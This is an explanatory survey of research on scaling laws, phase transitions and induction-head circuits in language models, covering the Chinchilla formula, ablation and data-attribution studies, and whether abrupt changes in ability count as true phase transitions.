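# Joining scaling laws, phase transitions and mechanistic interpretability in one account of neural networks

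## What do scaling laws, phase transitions and circuit studies each describe?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training sets by repeated small corrections on data. Researchers study trained networks at two levels. Some measure how a whole network's performance improves as the network, its data and its training grow; the regularities they find are called scaling laws. Others study which parts inside a single network compute what, a field called mechanistic interpretability. Sudden changes seem to occur at both levels. An ability may be missing for a long stretch of training, or from every smaller network, and then appear quickly, sometimes together with a new internal mechanism. Many papers call these changes "phase transitions", a term from physics. Whether one theory can cover all three is an open question,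 and much of the difficulty comes from what each kind of study measures.

### Loss and the scaling law

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which are networks that learn to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on that prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.3 if it was one in ten, and zero if it was one. A language model's loss is the average of this number over a large body of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a network that gave every token the same probability would have had a loss of about 10.8.

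Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a program feeds the network a batch of text, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. To follow training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, one every 50 steps, but only about 15 of each large one, at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on. The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can tell when a change happened.

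Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each resource as long as the others were plentiful. The shape of the network, its depth and width, hardly mattered at a given parameter count. The formula that later work uses most comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), better known by the name of its model, Chinchilla:

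L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the network is trained. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. The five constants E, A, B, a and b were fitted to the final losses of many training runs, with models of up to 16 billion parameters, rather than derived.

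The last two terms together are the excess loss, L − E, and the exponents a and b determine how fast it falls. If data are so plentiful that the last term vanishes, log(L − E) = log A − a log N, which is a straight line with slope −a on a plot with logarithmic axes. Halving the excess loss then takes 2^(1/a) times as many parameters, which is about ten times as many for a = 0.3 and about a thousand times as many for a = 0.1. A theory that gets the exponent roughly right may therefore still be far off in its forecasts.

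The excess loss also has an exponent for compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly 6ND. For a fixed C, a larger model has to be trained on less data. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives aA/N^a = bB/D^b, so the best split keeps the two terms in a fixed proportion. The best N then grows as C^(b/(a+b)), the best D grows as C^(a/(a+b)), and the excess loss falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)). "The exponent" of a scaling law can therefore mean at least three numbers (a, b and ab/(a+b)), and anyone who claims to have explained it has to specify which.

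The formula also has a limited range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the range directly by fitting the Chinchilla formula to low-compute training runs and using it to predict high-compute ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A deeper theory should probably not reproduce the formula exactly, since the formula is an approximation.

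The loss is an average over every kind of prediction, from closing a bracket to finishing a proof, so a network could suddenly gain an ability with almost no visible effect on its loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared the loss to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it.

### Abrupt changes and phase transitions

An abrupt change is any fast rise or fall in a measured quantity, whatever its cause. Olsson and colleagues cite two well-known examples. Brown and co-workers, studying the language model GPT-3, found that arithmetic ability could change abruptly with model size even though the loss fell predictably. Power and co-workers described grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples rises from chance to near perfect long after the network has memorised the training examples.

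Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains phase transitions with a magnet. A magnet contains many atomic spins, and its magnetisation measures how far they line up. With no external field, the magnetisation is exactly zero at high temperature and grows gradually from zero as the magnet cools below a critical temperature. Magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity that tells the two phases apart, and temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies. When water boils, the order parameter is density, which jumps instead of changing gradually. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition and the magnet's gradual onset a continuous one. Because a phase transition can be gradual, steepness alone does not define it.

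A phase transition is defined by a point where the behaviour becomes non-analytic, meaning that no single smooth formula describes it across that point. *Phase Transitions in Finite Systems using Information Theory* (2007) ties this to a singularity in the thermodynamic potential, the function from which all the other quantities follow. Such a point cannot exist in a finite system, because the free energy comes from a sum of finitely many exponentials, one for each arrangement of the spins, and such a sum is always smooth. The curve gets steeper as the number of spins grows, but it becomes non-analytic only in the infinite limit. Kadanoff relates that physicists at a meeting in 1937 were so divided over whether the theory could produce a sharp transition that the chairman put the question to a vote.

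Every network is finite, so a steep curve from one network cannot establish a phase transition. The evidence has to come from how the curve changes as the system grows. A proposal must also specify an order parameter and a control parameter. For a language model, these might be, respectively, the strength of in-context learning (how much earlier text improves predictions later in the same text) and the amount of training data. Many papers on abrupt changes specify neither parameter and use "phase transition" only as a figure of speech.

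### Features, circuits and three tools

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that mechanistic interpretability does not yet have a shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, and they set out the field's working assumptions instead. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers assume that these numbers encode properties of the input, called features, and that successive layers combine features in structured circuits, which together implement an algorithm that a person can understand.

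Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. The more strongly the input has the property that the feature represents, the further the activations extend in that direction. A layer with 768 activations, the width of the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, has room for exactly 768 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, so the number of features can't be found by counting neurons. The overlap makes features interfere with one another. If three features share a plane at angles of 120 degrees, for example, reading any one of them also picks up minus half of each of the others. Superposition still works tolerably as long as few features are active at once.

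The induction head is the circuit that comes up most often in this subject. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head raises the probability of the token that followed it then. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The two heads form a circuit that works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

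Three tools supply most of the evidence about such parts. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a variable, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, gives the two standard objections. The network may not use the information that the probe finds, and a powerful probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. A good probe result therefore shows only that a variable is available.

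Ablation tests whether a network uses a component. The researcher removes the component's output, or replaces it with the output from a different input, and measures what the network can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Ablation gives causal evidence, but they point out that it can mislead. Removing an irrelevant head may make it look important by disrupting later layers that were tuned to its usual output. A second head may also compensate for the missing one and hide its importance.

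Researchers use sparse autoencoders to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each set of activations x as a weighted sum of directions, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. The directions come from a dictionary much larger than the number of activations, and nearly all the weights f are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one intelligible feature. But the number of features found depends partly on how large a dictionary and how sparse a sum the researcher chooses, which matters for any theory that needs to count features.

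### The three axes of scale

"Scale" can mean model size, the amount of data or the number of training steps. Studies of scaling laws, phase transitions and circuits tend to vary different ones.

| Kind of study | What it measures | What it usually varies |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Average loss, mostly at the end of training | Model size, data and compute, across many networks |
| Abrupt change | One ability, or one part of the loss | Training steps in one network, or model size across a family |
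| Circuit study | The role of a component | Often nothing; sometimes the checkpoints of one network |

Data and training steps are easy to confuse because, if a network sees every token only once, the number of tokens used is the number of steps times the batch size. The Chinchilla formula combines the effects of both in one term, B/D^b. Yet a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from the end of a run half as long, because the size of the updates shrinks over the course of each run. The Chinchilla study matched that schedule to the length of each run because the final loss depends on it. Kaplan and colleagues fit a separate law for steps, in which a term that falls as a power of S, the number of steps, replaces the data term. That law holds only after an initial transient. The best-studied abrupt change in language models also comes early in training, so a law of this kind may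 not cover it.

A result along one axis, such as training steps, does not carry over to another, such as model size. The in-context learning measure that Olsson and colleagues use jumps early in training, but its final value is nearly the same across model sizes, from a two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters.

Circuit studies are also hard to connect to scaling laws because testing circuits in large networks takes so much computation. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to ablate every head in turn grows with network size N as N^1.33, so a network ten times larger needs about 21 times as much. They could not complete the ablations for their large models. The causal evidence about circuits is therefore best in small networks, although scaling laws are of interest mainly for large ones.

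### The comparison with thermodynamics

Researchers have wanted a joint theory for nearly as long as language-model scaling laws have existed. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas regardless of its molecular details, and hoped for a "statistical mechanics" beneath this "thermodynamics". Scaling laws likewise relate a few bulk quantities (loss, compute, parameters and data). Two years later Olsson and colleagues, including five of the same people, filled in the lower level of the analogy, where circuits correspond to the particles. In physics, statistical mechanics joined the two levels by deriving the gas law from the average motion of enormous numbers of molecules.

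They also proposed starting with the formation of induction heads. In their models, this happened during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improved sharply and the loss curve showed a bump. The same event could therefore be described in terms of circuits, an abrupt change or loss, and they suggested that it might serve as a "Rosetta stone" between the fields. They had a practical reason to want one, because a scaling law can forecast a model's loss before training but not which abilities will come with that loss, and some of those may be dangerous and arrive abruptly.

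The comparison is attractive, but it was proposed as only vaguely analogous. Physicists could measure the masses and speeds of molecules independently of the gas law, whereas circuits differ from one another and nobody has a complete list of them for any large language model. The bump also occupies a small part of training, while a scaling law is supposed to hold over many orders of magnitude, so explaining the bump leaves most of the scaling law unexplained. Four years later, Simon and colleagues still describe interpretability as largely qualitative, and they write that no existing framework can reliably predict the scaling exponents of realistic models.

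### Four tests

An analogy of this kind is easy to extend and hard to refute. Four questions give a proposal something to fail.

1. Are its units identified independently of the loss? If a "skill" is by definition whatever produces a drop in the loss, then it is no discovery that skills add up to the loss curve. Probes, ablations or sparse autoencoders have to find the units first.

2. Does it derive the exponent from measured properties of those units? Power laws arise from a wide variety of sources, as Kaplan and colleagues already noted, so a theory earns little credit for producing a straight line on logarithmic axes. It has to give the slope from something measured elsewhere, without a free constant that takes up the difference.

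3. Does it predict when an abrupt change comes? The prediction should be a number of steps, tokens or parameters, stated before the training run. Almost any account can accommodate a jump that has already happened.

4. Does it survive intervention in a real language model? If a unit carries a certain share of the loss, removing it should raise the loss by about that share, and delaying its formation should delay the ability that depends on it. Success in a small network on an artificial task is a reason to run this test on a language model trained on ordinary text, where many mechanisms form at once and can stand in for one another.

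## What did induction heads show about the link between circuits and loss?

Olsson and colleagues proposed induction heads as a starting point for a joint theory. They also argued that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. The argument is strong for very small models and gets weaker as models grow.

### How the two heads work

Suppose a network has read the five tokens "red fox ran . red" and has to predict the sixth. Repeating the earlier pattern gives "fox". To do this, the network has to carry information from position 2 to position 5, and it can identify position 2 as the right place only by the token before it, "red".

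An attention head computes three lists of numbers from the activations at each position: a query, a key and a value. The score between the current position i and an earlier position j is the dot product q_i · k_j, which is large when the query and the key point the same way. The head turns its scores into weights that add up to one, uses them to average the values, and writes the result into the activations at position i. In the example, two heads each do part of the computation.

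1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. Position 2 now carries the information that "red" came before it, position 3 that "fox" came before it, and so on.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at position 5 from the current token, "red". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, which receives most of the weight.
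3. The value at position 2 encodes "fox". The induction head writes it into position 5 in a form that raises the probability of "fox" as the next token.

A single ordinary attention layer can't do this. Its scores depend only on the tokens at the two positions it compares, so the key at position 2 cannot reflect the token at position 1. There is also more than one way to build the circuit, because "induction head" describes a function rather than one arrangement of weights. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version in which the earlier head finds the previous "red" and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

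To identify the heads, they test for that function by giving the model the same sequence of random tokens twice. In the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy, and should make the model more likely to predict it. The head's prefix matching score is the share of its attention that falls on that token. The test identifies the heads without using the training loss.

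### The evidence from 34 models

The 34 transformers included small models of one to six layers and a series of six larger ones, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Some of the small models had only attention layers. The others, like ordinary language models, also had MLP layers, which process each position separately. The measure of in-context learning was the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th.

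In every model with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high late in the text as it is early on (as a geometric average, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). In the small models, the window ran from about 1 to 3 billion training tokens. Prefix matching scores rose in the same window, and the loss fell faster than it did just before or after, which produced the bump.

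The changes on individual tokens fit the copying mechanism well. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two instances of "Mrs Dursley". A copying rule explains that mistake much better than a general improvement in language ability does.

Coincidence in time is still weak evidence, especially for the large models. Most of them had no checkpoints between about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so any changes in that interval look simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues also suggest a possible common cause. The network may first learn to combine the outputs of different layers at this point, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

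They therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the key at its own position and the key at the position before:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

The network learns the number α, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Each position can now be matched on the token before it without an earlier head. If induction causes the abrupt change, one-layer models should now show it and two-layer models should show it sooner, and both happened. This is good evidence that the ability to match on the previous token controls when the change happens. The modified models had only one or two layers, so the result doesn't show how much of in-context learning in a large model works this way.

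Ablation addresses that question more directly. In the small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to supply nearly all the in-context learning from the start of the change to the end of training. This result is fairly easy to interpret because the output of such a model is close to a sum of the heads' contributions. In models with MLP layers, the contributions interact, and Olsson and colleagues treat the ablations there as only suggestive of what share of in-context learning the heads supply. They did not ablate the full-scale models, where their evidence that induction heads supply most in-context learning is correlational.

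In a comment published with the induction heads paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in the easiest case, two-layer attention-only models. His group replaced each head's attention weights with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this prevented. For the previous-token head, the ideal pattern prevented 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches and to the first token prevented about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. About a quarter of the induction head's effect on the loss therefore came from something the textbook algorithm leaves out.

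The evidence for large models also includes examples from the 13-billion-parameter model, where some heads that pass the random-token test also do more abstract work. One attends to the matching word when a sentence is repeated in another language. Another, given lines that each pair a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. So the copying rule may extend to "find something similar and continue in the same way". But these few examples don't show what fraction of in-context learning such heads perform.

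### Two links to scaling laws

The first link is an exception to a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had found that one-layer transformers do not follow the same law as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is because one-layer models lack induction heads. In their small models, the loss curves of deeper networks do first separate from the one-layer curve at the bump. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it against the scaling law itself. The obvious test would be to train one-layer smeared-key models of many widths and see whether their losses fall on the line for deeper models.

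The second link, the nearly constant final score for in-context learning, is harder to fit into a theory that joins circuits to scaling laws. Let L_i(N) be the loss at the i-th token in a model with N parameters. If L_50(N) − L_500(N) ≈ 0.4 for every N, then enlarging the model must lower L_50 and L_500 by about the same amount. The part of the loss that this score measures therefore contributes almost nothing to the slope of the scaling law in N. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, where there is little context to copy from.

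Large and small models may use context differently despite the constant score. Large models start from a lower loss at token 50, so a further reduction of 0.4 may be harder and may need additional mechanisms. No one has explained why the two effects would cancel so neatly. Olsson and colleagues noticed another unexplained pattern, in which loss falls faster per unit of log training tokens in larger models before the change and in smaller models after it.

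### Damage from repeated data

Another way to connect a circuit with a scaling law is to make models deviate from the law and then look inside them. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, did this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the training text appeared only once, but a small subset was repeated many times. They then measured the loss on fresh text.

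The damage was largest at an intermediate number of repetitions. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, making up 10% of all training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters performed almost as badly as one with 340 million trained normally. The damage was small when data was repeated only a few times, or when a very small subset was repeated a very large number of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the middle range the model can memorise the subset but must use much of its capacity to do it. With about 120 repetitions, loss also no longer followed the scaling law's usual straight line on logarithmic axes beyond roughly 100 million parameters.

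Repeated training data harmed copying far more than it harmed the average loss. Hernandez and colleagues compared the two effects by finding the size of a normally trained model that would do equally badly. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful repetition rate, the loss on ordinary text matched that of a model up to 1.15 times smaller. On a test of one paragraph copied 11 times, performance fell to that of a model up to three times smaller. Prefix matching scores fell to those of a model about 1.5 times smaller on average, though another passage of the paper gives a factor of two.

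Here a departure from a scaling law accompanies measurable damage to a known circuit, which is stronger evidence of a link than a coincidence in timing. But repetition changes many things in a network at once, and the results don't fit a simple causal chain. Copying deteriorated much more than prefix matching, and prefix matching suffered disproportionately only when the repeated share was small. Damage to the induction heads may have been just one of several effects of repetition. To show that this damage raised the loss, someone would have to restore the heads in a damaged model and measure how much of the increase in loss disappeared.

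### Why the change is abrupt

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, analysed the parts of the circuit as it formed. They trained two-layer attention-only networks on an artificial task. Each input contained two labelled images, followed by a third image of the same kind as one of them, which the network had to label. The labels were assigned at random in every input, so the network could find the answer only from the context.

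The loss first settled at log 2, about 0.69, which is the loss of a network that gives each of the two labels in view a probability of one half. It then dropped to nearly zero as the induction heads formed, and accuracy rose from 50% to 99.99%. In this setting the link between circuit and loss is almost complete, but the task was built so that only matching and copying could solve it.

Several heads did the same job. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker ones together made up for it. The strongest head alone did about as well as all the others combined. When Singh and colleagues disabled all but one of the second-layer heads throughout training, the network still learned the task, though somewhat later. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were also many-to-many.

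To find what triggers the drop, they held chosen activations at fixed values throughout training, a method they call clamping. They identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly and whose interaction may cause the seemingly discontinuous change. One subcircuit copies the label from the context to the output. Earlier work had mostly assumed this step was easy and focused on how the head finds the right token to copy.

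The loss can fall abruptly even when every part of the network changes smoothly. Suppose the circuit's benefit is the product of three strengths, s₁s₂s₃, because copying and matching are each useless without the other. The gradient on s₁ is then proportional to s₂s₃. When all three strengths grow from 0.1 to 0.5, s₂s₃ grows from 0.01 to 0.25, so the gradient becomes 25 times as large. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then falls quickly.

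The change can also happen in several steps. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) describes an experiment in which Edelman and co-workers trained networks on sequences from randomly chosen Markov chains, where each symbol depends only on the one before. The networks first gave every symbol the same probability, then used the frequencies of single symbols in the context, and finally used the frequencies of pairs, which requires induction heads. Some in-context learning can therefore appear before induction heads form.

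### Predicting when induction heads form

The main experiment of Aoyama and colleagues asks whether the training setup determines the date of the change. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size and the context length, and also analysed the checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly released models, up to 7 billion parameters. They took the point at which the best prefix matching score starts to climb as the moment of formation. Their fitted formula is

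S* = T / (m^0.37 ℓ^0.62), with T ≈ 574,000

where S* is the number of training steps before formation, m the number of sequences in a batch and ℓ the number of tokens in each sequence. Since each step uses mℓ tokens, the number of tokens before formation is D* = T m^0.63 ℓ^0.38. Doubling the batch size therefore brings formation forward by about 23% in steps but delays it by about 55% in tokens. This helps explain why published dates range from 64 million tokens to several billion.

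Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across runs that used between 500 and 2 million tokens per step. This correlation is somewhat inflated because both counts depend on the product mℓ. The formula is still the closest thing so far to a forecast of when a circuit will form, and anyone can test it on other models.

The small models of Olsson and colleagues provide such a test. They were trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens with about a million tokens per step, which implies batches of 128 sequences. For this setup the formula gives about 360 steps, or 0.4 billion tokens, but the change came at 1 to 3 billion. The sequences were four times as long as the longest in the fit, and Aoyama and colleagues note that long contexts can also delay formation by making the right token harder to find. The learning rate in Olsson and colleagues'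 models was also still rising until 1.5 billion tokens. Either difference might explain the gap, but for now the formula looks reliable only within the range of setups it was fitted to.

The training data determine whether induction heads form at all. In a second experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on generated text with controlled statistics, including how often a token A recurs after an earlier pair AB (f) and how often B follows it again (r). The reliability of the repetition, r, mattered more than its frequency, f. The boundary between models that formed the heads and models that didn't lay near r = 0.156 f^(−0.378). If one token in ten is such a recurrence, B has to follow A again about 37% of the time for the heads to form. If only one in a hundred is, B has to follow about 89% of the time.

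Their last result was that, with the context length fixed, larger batches made induction heads form earlier and lowered the final loss, but only up to a batch size of 64. Above that, the heads formed slightly earlier still, but the final loss got worse. Earlier formation therefore does not guarantee a better model. Together with the finding about model size, this makes it hard to infer the scaling law from when the heads form.

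### Changing the date through the data

If particular texts drive the formation of induction heads, removing those texts should delay it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tried this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, using Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They first estimated the influence of each training sample z on a given head:

I(z) ≈ −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here f measures how well the head performs induction, and ∇f is the direction of change in the head's weights that would raise f fastest. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on sample z depends on the same weights. H is the curvature of the training loss, which corrects for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. A sample has high influence if training on it changes the weights in a way that makes the head better at induction.

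They then repeated the relevant stretch of training. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or suppressed the induction heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had neither effect. Much of the influential text was highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database records and meaningless repeated strings. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, more repetition made the prefix matching score climb faster without changing when the climb began, so part of the apparent delay here may be a slower climb.

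The influential samples were spread evenly over training, and no special batch of text set off the change. The heads continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues masked 95% of the samples in the window, and in most cases they ended up about as strong as those of the original model. This suggests a steady accumulation that eventually reaches a critical point, which fits Singh and colleagues' finding of subcircuits that develop smoothly.

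The in-context learning score moved with the induction heads, falling when the influential samples were removed and rising when more were added. This comes close to passing the test of intervention in a real language model. It is also the best evidence for the original claim since 2022, because the models had MLP layers and were trained on ordinary text. But the intervention changes the data and affects the heads only indirectly. Repetitive text may also train other mechanisms that use context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such confounders. A cleaner test would block the heads throughout training, as Singh and colleagues did in their artificial task, and measure how much of the score still developed.

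### Two events in models with a billion parameters

In June 2026, Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked attention heads across checkpoints of three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The event appeared to consist of two phenomena, which Xu concludes cannot be identified with a single transition.

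One of the two is the formation of induction heads, and the other is the formation of attention sinks, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. OLMo had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but half of its heads did not become sinks until 264 billion. In OLMoE, the corresponding figures were 20 billion and 419 billion. Sinks spread abruptly in OLMo, from 7% to 70% of heads between two neighbouring checkpoints, and gradually in OLMoE, although both models trained on the same collection of web text.

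The size of the gap depends on the milestones, because three induction heads mark the start of one process, while sinks in half of all heads mark a later stage of the other. OLMoE already had some sinks at its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, and they made up 10% of its heads by 41 billion, only about twice the token count for induction. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show which process started first. Each model is also a single training run. The evidence supports the view that sinks keep spreading long after induction heads have formed, but not the stronger claim that the two are cleanly separated events.

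These findings are consistent with Olsson and colleagues, who made no claim about attention sinks. Xu did not measure the loss curve or in-context learning over training, so the study cannot show that induction heads and the bump occur separately. But the results are a reason not to use "the induction phase transition" as a name for everything that happens to attention during training.

Xu also found that the number of induction heads settled early but the heads themselves changed, which matters more for a theory that counts circuits. The set that first passed the test and the set at the end of training shared only about a third of their combined members. In Pythia, some of the early heads later lost the induction pattern and turned into attention sinks. Removing these heads when they had just formed cut accuracy on an artificial induction task by 10 percentage points, but removing them at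 the end of training made no difference.

Other heads kept contributing in a different role. One head in OLMoE went from 156 times the baseline attention on the induction target to no more than the baseline, yet removing it still lowered the score by 3 points on a task where the whole model scored only 4 to 5%. It now attended to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is the first step of the alternative mechanism in GPT-2. The standard test for induction heads does not detect such a head. If a theory treats single heads as its units, their number and identity depend on the point in training and the test used, so it would do better to treat the function the heads perform together as the unit.

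The claim about in-context learning has also narrowed. Olsson and colleagues used the term for the fall in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text, whereas many researchers use it for the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. According to Yin and Steinhardt, whose work Aoyama and colleagues cite, that ability comes from a different set of heads, called function vector heads. The evidence that induction heads cause the fall in loss is convincing in small attention-only models and reasonably good in models with up to 160 million parameters. For models with billions of parameters, the case still rests mainly on their resemblance to small ones, and the ablations that would settle it are missing.

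## When is a sudden change in ability a phase transition?

Induction heads form abruptly, but an abrupt change is not necessarily a phase transition. A steep curve can result from how researchers score answers, from the ordinary mathematics of training, or from a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Each explanation needs different evidence, and only a phase transition requires a system that grows without limit. The causes can also combine; for example, scoring and training may each make the same curve steeper.

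### Jumps that come from scoring

In 2022, Wei and co-workers collected cases in which language models scored near chance on a task until they reached a certain size and then did much better. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this became the most widely used definition.

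Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Accuracy on a whole answer is all or nothing, but with a measure that gives partial credit, such as the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, the improvement tends to be smooth and predictable.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a network gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The whole answer is correct with probability q^10. As q rises from 0.7 to 0.9 to 0.99, this probability rises from about 0.03 to 0.35 to 0.90. The network improves steadily on single tokens, but a graph of fully correct answers makes the ability seem to appear suddenly.

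A short calculation shows how far this explanation can go. Let ε = −ln q be the loss per answer token, so that an answer of n tokens is correct with probability e^(−nε). If ε falls as a power law in model size, ε = cN^(−a), the probability of a correct answer is

exp(−n c N^(−a))

On a logarithmic axis for N, a longer answer moves this curve to the right without making it steeper. The curve is also gradual. Raising q from 0.7 to 0.99 means reducing ε by a factor of 35, which takes about 150,000 times as many parameters when a = 0.3. So if the loss on a task falls no faster than the average loss typically does, the "jump" under all-or-nothing scoring spans five orders of magnitude in N. Such scoring can exaggerate a fairly fast improvement, but the speed of improvement on that task still needs an explanation.

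There are other replies to Schaeffer and co-workers. The all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A smooth measure also doesn't explain why a model improves. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about the smooth decline in loss that Wei's group had already found beneath the abrupt benchmark scores. Finally, some abrupt changes appear in the loss itself, which already gives partial credit. Examples are the bump that accompanies induction heads and the late fall in test loss during grokking.

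Differences between training runs can also make a gradual trend look sudden. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the data, can end with different abilities. Suppose each run either learns a skill completely or not at all, and the chance of learning it is 20%, 50% and 80% at three model sizes. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smallest fail and the largest succeed, which looks like a threshold. The average over many seeds would rise smoothly. A metric that gives partial credit does not help here, because each network either has the skill or lacks it. Training many networks at each size solves the problem, but few people can afford to do this with large language models.

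### The S-curve of a two-layer network

A network with only two weights can also improve rapidly after a long period of little progress in training. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should study such models, which they call layerwise linear, before attributing abrupt learning to anything more complicated.

Take a network that multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v, so that its output is uvx. It has to learn the target sx. If the inputs have mean zero and variance 1, the loss is ½(uv − s)². Training in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

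du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv)

Each weight therefore learns at a speed proportional to the other weight. Now let a = uv be the strength of the whole path (a is not the scaling exponent here). By the product rule, da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a). If the weights start out equal, they stay equal, and u² + v² = 2a. This gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

with the solution

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

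where a₀ is the strength at the start. While a is small, it grows exponentially, but from such a low base that the output hardly changes. Growth slows down only when a approaches s. The path reaches half its final strength at

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s)

For a₀ = 0.001 and s = 1, the wait is about 3.5 time units. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units, whatever the starting strength. A starting strength a thousand times smaller doubles the wait to 6.9 units, so the same rise looks more sudden on a graph of the whole run.

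The loss also drops suddenly, from 0.5 at the start and 0.45 at t = 2 to 0.001 by t = 5. No change of metric turns this into steady progress from the first step. But this is not a phase transition, because the formula is smooth at every moment and the network has only two weights. Multiplying one weight by the other is enough to produce the sudden drop, as in the circuit of three interacting parts that Singh and colleagues studied. A network with a single weight θ follows dθ/dt = s − θ, so it learns fastest at the beginning, and θ reaches half its final value after 0.7 units of time.

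With several input features, each has its own curve, which rises at a speed proportional to the feature's variance. Suppose two features have variances 1 and ¼, with s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001 for both. When the first path reaches 90% of its final strength, the second is at about 1%, so the loss falls in separate steps. Nam and colleagues tested this picture on a non-linear two-layer network that had to learn many tasks of different frequency. They calibrated the linear model on the first task, and it then tracked the learning of the later ones well.

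*The emergence of sparse attention* combines a toy model with small transformers trained on a form of linear regression, and finds that the time at which attention becomes concentrated on a few tokens depends on the task according to power laws. An abrupt change can therefore happen at a predictable time.

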